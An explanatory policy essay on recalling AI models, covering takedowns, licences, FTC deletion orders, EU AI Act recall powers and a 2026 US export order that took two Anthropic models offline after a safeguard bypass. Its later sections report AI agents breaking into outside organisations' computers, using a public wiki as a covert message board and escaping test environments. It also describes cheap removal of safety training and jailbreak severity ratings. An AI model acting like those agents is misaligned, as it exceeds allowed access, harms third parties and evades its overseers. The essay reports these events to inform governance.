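Hosting sites are the easiest place to act on a recall. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive internet forum, after more than a thousand downloads. Blocking a popular page stops most casual users from finding a model, and a site can also remove altered versions that mention the original by name. Blocking works best in the first few hours, when few copies exist elsewhere. After that, people can use other sites, including ones in countries that ignore takedown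 requests.

Licences have more influence over businesses. Meta's Llama licences and the licence that Google used for Gemma in 2025 let the publisher end a user's rights if the user breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the model. The Llama licences don't let Meta end the rights of a user who has followed the terms just because Meta has found a new danger. The publishers of some image generators used a licence to ask users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. A bank would probably obey a demand to delete or update a model, because it has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but a criminal would not, and the publisher usually has no list of everyone who has the model.

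Cloud companies could refuse to run a recalled model for large customers. O'Brien and colleagues noted that most large-scale AI use runs on rented computers, whose owners already know how many chips each customer uses. As an example, they suggested identity checks for new customers who rent more than 1,000 chips for three months.

How much this helps depends on the model's size. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Running it at full speed requires at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which few people have at home. But 13 chips is far below the suggested check's threshold of 1,000, so the check would catch somebody serving the model to a large public and miss somebody using it for a single project. A compressed model with seven billion weights needs only about four gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop, where no cloud company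 can see it. Checking what smaller customers run would also mean inspecting their private work.

Safeguards trained into a model's weights stay in every copy, but users can often remove them. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid most of the safety training in the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. Such training mainly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and a little more training can reverse this.

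Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to last longer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by the research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, tested this by filtering out texts related to biological weapons. The resulting models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of relevant material. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The method also suits a body of knowledge better than a general skill such as programming, which is useful to both attackers and defenders. Filtering is an upfront measure because the developer has to choose the data before training.

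Together, these controls can make a withdrawn model less convenient to use and keep it out of most commercial products, though none of them amounts to a recall. They are worth using when the danger comes from ordinary use, but they offer much less protection against a few determined people.

### Court and agency orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and privacy rules, can order a company that wrongly obtained personal data to delete the data and anything it built from them, including AI models. Such an order is the nearest thing to a model recall in established American law. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the rule that wrongdoers must give up the profits from their wrongdoing.

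The FTC used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. A clearer case followed in 2021 against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The company had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition software and had misled some customers about whether the feature was switched on. The settlement required it to delete the models and algorithms developed with those pictures within 90 days. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete any algorithms derived from data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

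In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The company's system had wrongly marked some customers as likely shoplifters, and staff had followed, searched or accused them. The FTC also required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms built from them, and to tell outside companies that held copies to delete them too. That last requirement resembles a product recall because it covers copies held outside the company.

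The FTC uses these orders to punish companies for how they got their data or used their systems. It could order a company to delete a harmless model because the company had deceived the people whose photographs it used, but it would not have this reason to order the deletion of an extremely dangerous model trained entirely on lawful data.

The remedy would also be hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Everalbum's software had one purpose and depended heavily on one collection of photographs. A large language model learns from trillions of words, and deleting the whole model because a small part of the data was unlawful might destroy hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of work. Developers could try to remove only the influence of the disputed data, which researchers call unlearning, but Afdideh and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. If the developer had published the weights,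 an order against it would not bind people who had downloaded them.

### The argument for checks before an open release

A publisher that can't take a model back has a much stronger reason to test it first. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who testified alongside Russell and Amodei, wanted the government to define which systems were dangerous and have developers evaluate future models carefully before releasing them. He had supported open source throughout his scientific career, but thought a small minority of software was too dangerous to share.

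The tests for an open release should also be different. A hosted model reaches the public with its filters in place, so its developer can reasonably test the model and filters together. The developer of an open model has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, and concluded that even this version fell short of its threshold for high risk. The value of such a test depends on how well the company imitates an attacker, and later training methods may work better than the ones it used.

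A developer could also offer a model as a hosted service for several months before publishing the weights. Ordinary use would then expose some faults while the developer could still correct them, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI did something similar in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in four stages, from smallest to largest. A hosted trial can't show what people will do once they can retrain the model, but its only burden on the public is a longer wait for the weights.

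Supporters of open weights reply that regulators should consider only the extra risk a new model creates. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). If a criminal can get the same help from a search engine or an older model, blocking the new model prevents little harm. That year, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open models and prepare to act, but found too little evidence to justify restricting them.

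Publishing a model's weights has benefits that a recall power would reduce. Outside researchers can examine the weights for faults that the developer missed, and a hospital can run the model without sending patient records to another company. Users also keep control of a model they have downloaded, so nobody could have taken GPT-4o away from the #Keep4o protesters if they had been able to download it. A government could also misuse a recall power, and a law in one country would not stop developers elsewhere from publishing their models.

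Amodei accepted part of this case in 2023, telling senators that small and medium-sized open models posed limited risks and that even the largest ones released by then were not very dangerous. Amodei was concerned about the more capable models that would follow. The argument from extra risk is strong when similar models are already available for download, since one more changes little. It is weakest for the first open model with a seriously dangerous ability, because the publisher could not correct a mistaken estimate of the risk.

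## The European Union combines entry rules with recall powers, 2024 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, works much like European law on toys or lifts. A product has to meet certain requirements before sale, and authorities can later order the seller to withdraw or recall it. The Act has one set of rules for AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and another for the general-purpose models on which companies build many of those systems. National authorities enforce most of the rules on systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on models through its AI Office.

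Apart from its bans on a few practices, the Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams, rates borrowers or assists in robotic surgery.

### Checks before sale

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. According to VDE, a German engineering association that also tests products, providers of most listed uses do this assessment themselves. A company that sells hiring software therefore self-certifies, as an American carmaker does. Some face recognition and other biometric systems need an outside assessor, unless the provider has followed official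 standards. AI in a product that already has its own safety law, such as a medical device, goes through that law's procedure.

A provider that substantially modifies its system needs a new assessment, unless it planned and documented the change in advance. This exception resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans. The FDA reviews a device maker's plan, but nobody outside the company has to review the plan for a self-assessed hiring program.

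### Duties after sale

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance for as long as it is in use. This monitoring matters most for systems that continue to learn after sale (Recital 155). The Commission was originally supposed to impose a standard template for the monitoring plans. Under amendments passed in 2026, it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027, so providers can largely design their own monitoring.

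Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two if the system has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure such as a power grid. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. The provider must also investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This precaution is useful because a hasty software repair can destroy the evidence.

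Only actual harm counts as a serious incident, so near misses are excluded. The American crash-reporting order has the same gap. Harm includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a provider would have to report a hiring program that unlawfully rejected women.

Article 20 requires a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. This duty covers only breaches of the Act, whereas an American carmaker must also fix a dangerous defect in a car that meets every standard. Article 82 partly fills this gap by letting national authorities demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people.

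If the provider does nothing, the national authority can act under Article 79. For example, a Spanish authority could do so if it had good reason to believe that a hiring program discriminates against older applicants.

1. The authority evaluates the program against the Act's requirements. Article 79 sets no deadline for this.
2. If it finds a breach, it orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the program within a set period, which cannot exceed 15 working days.
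3. If the problem extends beyond Spain, it informs the Commission and the other member states.
4. If the provider fails to act in time, the authority restricts or bans the program in Spain, or has it withdrawn or recalled.
5. The Commission and the other countries have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice. If nobody objects, the measure stands, and the other national authorities must restrict the program in their own markets.

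The limit of 15 working days is short by the standards of vehicle recalls, but it applies only to R in the earlier formula for harm, the time needed to deliver a remedy. The authority could spend months on its evaluation first. The limit may also affect which remedy a provider chooses. A company can switch off a hosted hiring program in an afternoon, but retraining and retesting it could easily take longer than the limit allows.

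### Why the entry rules came late

The high-risk requirements were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The amending regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change the timetable for the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
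|---|---|---|
| Providers' duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Incident reports and the national procedure (Articles 73 and 79) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

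The main reason was that the technical standards, which the Commission had requested by April 2025, were late. The Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but gives no figure. Europe's standards bodies were supposed to supply the detail, and a provider that followed their standards would be presumed to comply. Without them, a company would have had to guess what an inspector would accept. Many countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that would do the inspecting. According to the regulation, keeping the original date would have raised costs too much.

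An entry rule cannot work until somebody has written a usable test, but the Commission can question a model's provider or order a correction without waiting for a standard. So for at least 16 months, Europe will have recall powers over general-purpose models but no entry requirements for the hiring and credit systems the Act was originally meant to regulate.

The delay also weakens some of the controls that apply after sale. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the law, the provider's duty to recall a faulty system is in the postponed part of the Act. The incident-reporting duty formally began in August 2026, according to the site's page on Article 73. It probably has little effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027. National authorities can already use Article 79, which is not limited to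 high-risk systems, against banned practices.

Many older systems will remain exempt after the new requirements begin. If a provider has lawfully sold one copy of a system before the start date, it can keep selling that design until it makes a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives companies a reason to release products before December 2027 and then avoid significant changes, even ones that would make the products safer.

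The exemption for older systems covers the whole Act except the bans, so it appears to remove the monitoring, reporting and recall duties as well. American vehicle law is stricter on this point, because its recalls also cover old cars.

The Act gained one new entry rule in 2026. Since 2 December, it has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company may not sell a system designed to produce such material. If a system could foreseeably and repeatedly produce it, the company must build in reasonable safeguards before selling the system. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report, so the ban combines a condition for release with a continuing duty to fix problems. Under the regulation, what counts as reasonable depends partly on how the provider distributes the system,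 for example as an open-source release.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

No European authority has to approve a general-purpose model before its release, but the provider must document the model and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the dangers, and protect their models from theft. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

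The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and other information under Article 91. A request must state its purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, using its own staff or independent experts. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to request the model's weights and as much access as the provider's employees have. Evaluators can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what they test.

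Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a provider that refuses one can be fined. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not set this condition for a recall, which only has to be necessary and appropriate. On paper, the test is therefore looser for the more drastic measure, though a court would probably expect strong evidence for it.

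Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could pay up to €300 million, while the maximum for one with €100 million would be €15 million, or 15% of turnover. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. It must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The provider can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

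The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so if the provider appears to have broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. However, Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act do not mention interim measures, so a provider might argue in court that the Commission gave itself a power that the Act does not contain.

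### Talks before an order

The AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests information, access or corrective measures. If the Office is considering measures, it can set out its concerns, and the provider can propose a remedy. For example, the provider of a model that gives too much help with cyberattacks might promise to add filters and restrict the riskiest functions to approved customers. The Commission can make such a promise binding and close the case, and it can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks the promise.

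The AI Office also holds less formal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls these "a first tool of choice" and expects to use formal powers when the talks are not enough. This approach saves time, and a small office can learn a great deal from engineers who are willing to talk. American regulators also rely heavily on the threat of an order.

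The disadvantage is that a model provider can settle a problem in talks with the AI Office without publishing anything, whereas a carmaker has to file a public recall report. Outsiders therefore learn little, and researchers can't easily check whether the correction worked.

### What recalling a model would mean

The Act defines "recall" and "withdrawal" for AI systems but not for models. Under Article 3, recalling a system means returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Withdrawing a system means preventing it from reaching the market when it is already in the supply chain. Article 93 uses the same words for models, so the Commission would have to work out what they require in that case.

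The definitions transfer fairly easily to a hosted model. A withdrawal would stop the provider from accepting new European customers, and a recall would also cut off existing ones. The recall would affect other companies' products as well. If a hospital's software used the model to summarise patient records, that function would fail until the hospital's supplier switched to another model.

Downloaded weights are harder to deal with because the publisher cannot reach the copies. The Commission could ask the publisher to take down the official files and warn users, but Article 93 covers only the model's provider, not everyone who runs a copy. National authorities could pursue businesses under Article 79, but would have to find that each system had broken the Act. The Act's definition of a recall refers only to systems that "deployers", its term for those who put a system to use, have received,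 and people who use AI privately don't count as deployers. An order to recall an open-weight model might therefore achieve little more than an order to withdraw it.

The Digital Omnibus gave the Commission another route that avoids some of this uncertainty. The AI Office now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It can withdraw or recall these systems, and the Act's definition fits them. For example, it could order a company to disable a chatbot in Europe and treat the underlying model as a separate case.

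A company that defies an order about such a system can also face a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For the company with €10 billion in turnover, that would be about €1.4 million a day. The penalties would take 219 days to equal the maximum fine under Article 101, so a very profitable company might be able to hold out for some time, but the total would keep growing until it complied.

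### The first requests and the agent incidents

The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August 2026. It required more than 30 companies to explain how they complied with copyright rules. These companies either had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

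The Commission sent separate requests to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they protected their models from theft by people or AI, how they monitored use after release, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and said that some other developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The figure of 30 therefore shows how widely the Commission was enforcing copyright rules, not how many companies it was questioning about safety.

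The requests followed several incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. More incidents came to light over the next few weeks, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. On 11 September researchers described an attack by OpenAI's agents in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes code written in the Ruby programming language.

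At the Commission's press briefing that day, a journalist asked about the incidents. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson, replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models. Cornelißen thought this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents, but considered a recall unlikely.

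The timing of OpenAI's report may matter more than the threat. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it doesn't set a deadline in days. A voluntary code of practice, which most of these providers have signed, allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the Graz incident for weeks before the company confirmed it. Regnier would not say when the report arrived, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was late.

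The EU was also starting to test models itself. By 10 September its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In October *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The steps reported by then were questions, tests and inquiries, with no order to recall a model.

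### Harm from models before release

The inquiries raised a difficult legal question because the Act regulates products on the market, but an agent can escape from a laboratory before its developer has sold anything. Euronews reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model excludes any model used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release, and Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If an unreleased model attacks a website during an internal test, its developer therefore has a good argument that the model was not regulated at the time.

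Article 2 does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test becomes a real-world test once the agent reaches somebody else's computer. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, meant to gather reliable data, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly.

Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The reference to development would have little purpose if the duty began only at release. A developer could reply that Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models as Article 3 defines them, so the exclusion in that definition still applies.

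Whether the exclusion applies may depend largely on which model the agent was using. If the model was already on sale in Europe, the exclusion would not help the developer, even if the incident happened inside its own laboratory. If it was an experimental version of a released model, lawyers would have to argue about whether it counted as a new model or an update to the old one. If it was entirely new, the developer's reading seems stronger.

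Even if the Act applies, a developer could have two further defenses. The RubyGems attack happened in May, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines, so OpenAI could object to a penalty for it. Some of the incidents also may not have been "serious" under the Act, which requires consequences such as major damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. Using a wiki as a message board might not qualify. OpenAI's report about it does not prove that it did, since a cautious company might file one anyway.

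A recall would also be the wrong remedy, because an unreleased model has no customers. The Commission could try to keep the model off the market, but that would not stop the developer from using it internally, which Anthropic's risk report treats as the more likely source of several kinds of serious harm. A request to reduce the risk would be more useful. It might require the developer to cut test machines off from the internet or have a person approve certain actions.

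Geography also limits the remedy. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Act covers any provider that supplies models in the EU, and the Commission can fine an American company. But sceptics pointed out in Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) that most leading developers are outside Europe. If the Commission barred a model from the European market, its developer could still run agents on computers in California, and they could reach a wiki in Graz.

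## The US order that took two AI models offline, June 2026, and what followed

On 12 June 2026, seven weeks before the European Commission gained its power to recall models, the US government used export law to take two AI models offline. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, so it had filters that blocked many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

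Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, issued the order by letter after the government learned of a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users within hours.

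With the June 2026 order, Washington apparently forced a commercial AI product offline for the first time (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The Commerce Department called the order a licence requirement, but in practice it was a recall, because it disabled the models for people already using them.

### The dispute over the danger

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares with Anthropic's. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both the company and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards. He said that officials then asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Sacks considered the weakness serious enough to help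 make a cyberweapon work, and described the order as a last resort.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said the government had assessed for itself the risk of letting the model spread, S&P Global (2026) reported.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, Anthropic said the weakness was narrow and had revealed only minor findings that other public models could match. The company later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), all eight could reproduce the most serious result in the report that had prompted the order.

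Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that finding, but it named the models, so other laboratories could check it. Neither Sacks nor Kessler gave comparable detail. The public evidence therefore supports Anthropic's account of how serious the weakness was. It does not establish whether the company had refused to fix the weakness, which matters because a government has a better case for an order if a company has already turned down a request.

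The company also argued that no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect, so requiring a recall for every narrow weakness would stop nearly all releases. But it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The order had supporters, including Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said it vindicated the Pentagon's decision to stop working with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, after Anthropic refused to provide a model without safeguards against its use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. That history made some people suspect that the government was singling Anthropic out. Rozenshtein noted that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, which is hard to explain if the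 abilities were the reason for the order.

Outside critics disagreed about who was to blame. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* collected several of their reactions. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, blamed Dario Amodei of Anthropic for "ridiculous fear mongering". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute agreed that Anthropic had invited strict controls, but thought the order politicised AI policy. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, found it "baffling" that the government would loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China while cutting off its allies from the models. Hendrix's *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* reports that a group of cybersecurity leaders organised by Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, urged the government to reverse the order.

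### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department can tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. It has mostly used these "is informed" letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters take effect immediately and do not need formal approval from other departments. Kessler confirmed that no such review had taken place.

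Under the same rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether this covers people who only use a hosted model, who send questions and get answers but never receive the weights. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not the same as releasing it.

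The government could reply that foreign laboratories train their own models on another model's answers, so access gives away some of the technology. But the rules on releases to foreigners in the United States exclude the compiled form of ordinary software, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Lutnick also cited a rule about military intelligence users in listed countries, including Russia and China, yet applied the order to foreigners of every nationality.

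Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible, partly because some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology. But the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. A week later the government lifted the controls.

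### The new filter and the terms of return

Anthropic trained a new filter to block the reported technique, and says it does so in more than 99% of cases. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5's filters were already stricter than those on earlier models, because Anthropic preferred to refuse some safe requests rather than let dangerous ones through.

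Attackers can keep trying, so the 99% figure would be less reassuring if the remaining 1% were useful to them. Anthropic says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help. The figure also covers only one technique, and the company expects people to find others.

Researchers from CAISI, the government's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did rate the old safeguards that highly, the case for taking Fable 5 offline looks weaker. But Anthropic did not publish CAISI's results with this summary, so outsiders cannot tell how much the new filter improved on the old one.

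On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, which was reasonable because Commerce knew who would be using it and could rely less on filters.

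Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models". AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* concludes that Commerce "strong-armed" Anthropic into changing its safety practices. The last condition gave the government a form of control over models Anthropic had yet to release, although the original action was against two released models.

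### What customers lost

Customers were without Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, though they could still use Opus 4.8 as a substitute. The shutdown came without warning. Simon Willison logged one last successful request before the service began returning errors, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. Vercel, which gives developers access to many models, had to suspend Fable 5 for all its users and could not tell them when it would return.

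Businesses could also be using the model without realising it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search for every internal tool that might call either model, since some software switches automatically to a provider's latest version. It also warned them to check customer contracts and data rules before moving work to a substitute.

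Some customers complained that the restored version refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding would go to Opus 4.8 and promised to refine the filter.

Foreign governments had a larger worry, that others could cut off technology they depended on. Several US allies had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". A week before the order, the White House had told US national security agencies to make sure that no supplier could disable an AI system they relied on.

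### How the order compares with a vehicle recall

| | US vehicle recall | The June order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A vehicle safety law with specific recall powers | Export controls, which the government had never used against access to an AI model |
| Definition of a defect | Courts have held that a significant number of failures in normal operation is enough | None in the letter |
| Evidence shown | The maker describes the defect in a public report | Only verbal evidence, according to Anthropic |
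| Chance to contest | The maker can argue its case before an order and in court | No formal hearing first, though Sacks says officials had asked for a repair |
| Scope | Vehicles with the defect | All foreign nationals by law, and all users in practice |
| Test of the remedy | The maker tests it, and the regulator can investigate whether it works | CAISI tested the new safeguards |
| Condition for return | Dealers can sell a new car once they have repaired it | Commerce had to be satisfied about the risks, after promises that also covered future models |

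The June order took effect much faster than a vehicle recall does. Anthropic disabled the models within hours, and no customer had to act. The government also had its own experts test the remedy before the public could use the model again. Waymo, by contrast, returned its robotaxis to freeways in June on its own judgement.

Speed mattered if the weakness was as dangerous as Sacks believed. A vehicle defect investigation can take years, and criminals could have used Fable 5 during a similar wait. But the government could have issued a public emergency order with written reasons and an expiry date, and let Anthropic contest the evidence while the models were offline. If the danger was smaller, it could have ordered a repair by a fixed date instead.

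Rozenshtein and Anthropic both want Congress to write a proper process. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have little choice but to keep issuing private orders to individual companies. The June letter set no standard that other developers could test their own models against, so they could not learn from it what would make a model unacceptable.

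### A scale for safeguard failures

After the order, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Ratings run from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The scale covers cybersecurity and is an early attempt to define what counts as a defect in a general-purpose model. A developer scores each jailbreak on four questions.

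| Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Other available tools or models can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| How many kinds of attack does it help with? | It works on a single weakness | It works on many targets or tasks |
| How much effort does an attack take? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
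| How easily can attackers learn the technique? | Finding it takes specialist knowledge, or its discoverer keeps it secret | It is already public |

The developer adds up the scores to get a provisional level. It can raise that level, for example if no quick fix is available, but cannot lower it. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, it scores 0 overall, however easy it is to use.

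The answer to the first question decides the June dispute. The weakness rates 0 if Anthropic was right that eight other models could do the same, but it could rate 3 or 4 if Sacks was right about the cyberweapon. An independent laboratory could settle this by giving Fable 5 and its rivals the same task, which is a clearer test than asking whether a model is "safe".

However, the baseline changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner can find Log4Shell.

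This makes sense for deciding where to send engineers first, since blocking one source of widely available help prevents little harm. It works less well as a legal definition of a defect. A car with a dangerous fuel tank is still defective even if every rival has the same tank. If all AI companies release models with a similar dangerous ability, the scale could rate each new jailbreak at 0 even as the total danger grows.

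The draft has other gaps as a basis for recalls. It does not cover biological weapons or agents that act without instructions. Anthropic says it would start countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but the scale sets no level at which a government should order a model offline. Companies that sell models wrote the scale, so a regulator would need to set its own threshold and have someone independent do the scoring.

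### Government testing before release

The June order came ten days after President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI. The executive order told agencies to create a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Officials and developers would also choose trusted partners for early access.

Testing before the launch had not prevented the dispute over Fable 5. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but the testing could not rule out narrower ones. Without an agreed threshold, the government and the company could still disagree about how to respond to the next one.

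After the June order, the framework was voluntary mainly in name. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow it. OpenAI gave the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this preview as mandatory, and Axios reported that OpenAI had called such reviews unsustainable. The threat of a recall was creating something close to a pre-release check, though Congress had not voted for one and developers had no published standard for passing it.

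### The Accord and the incident reports

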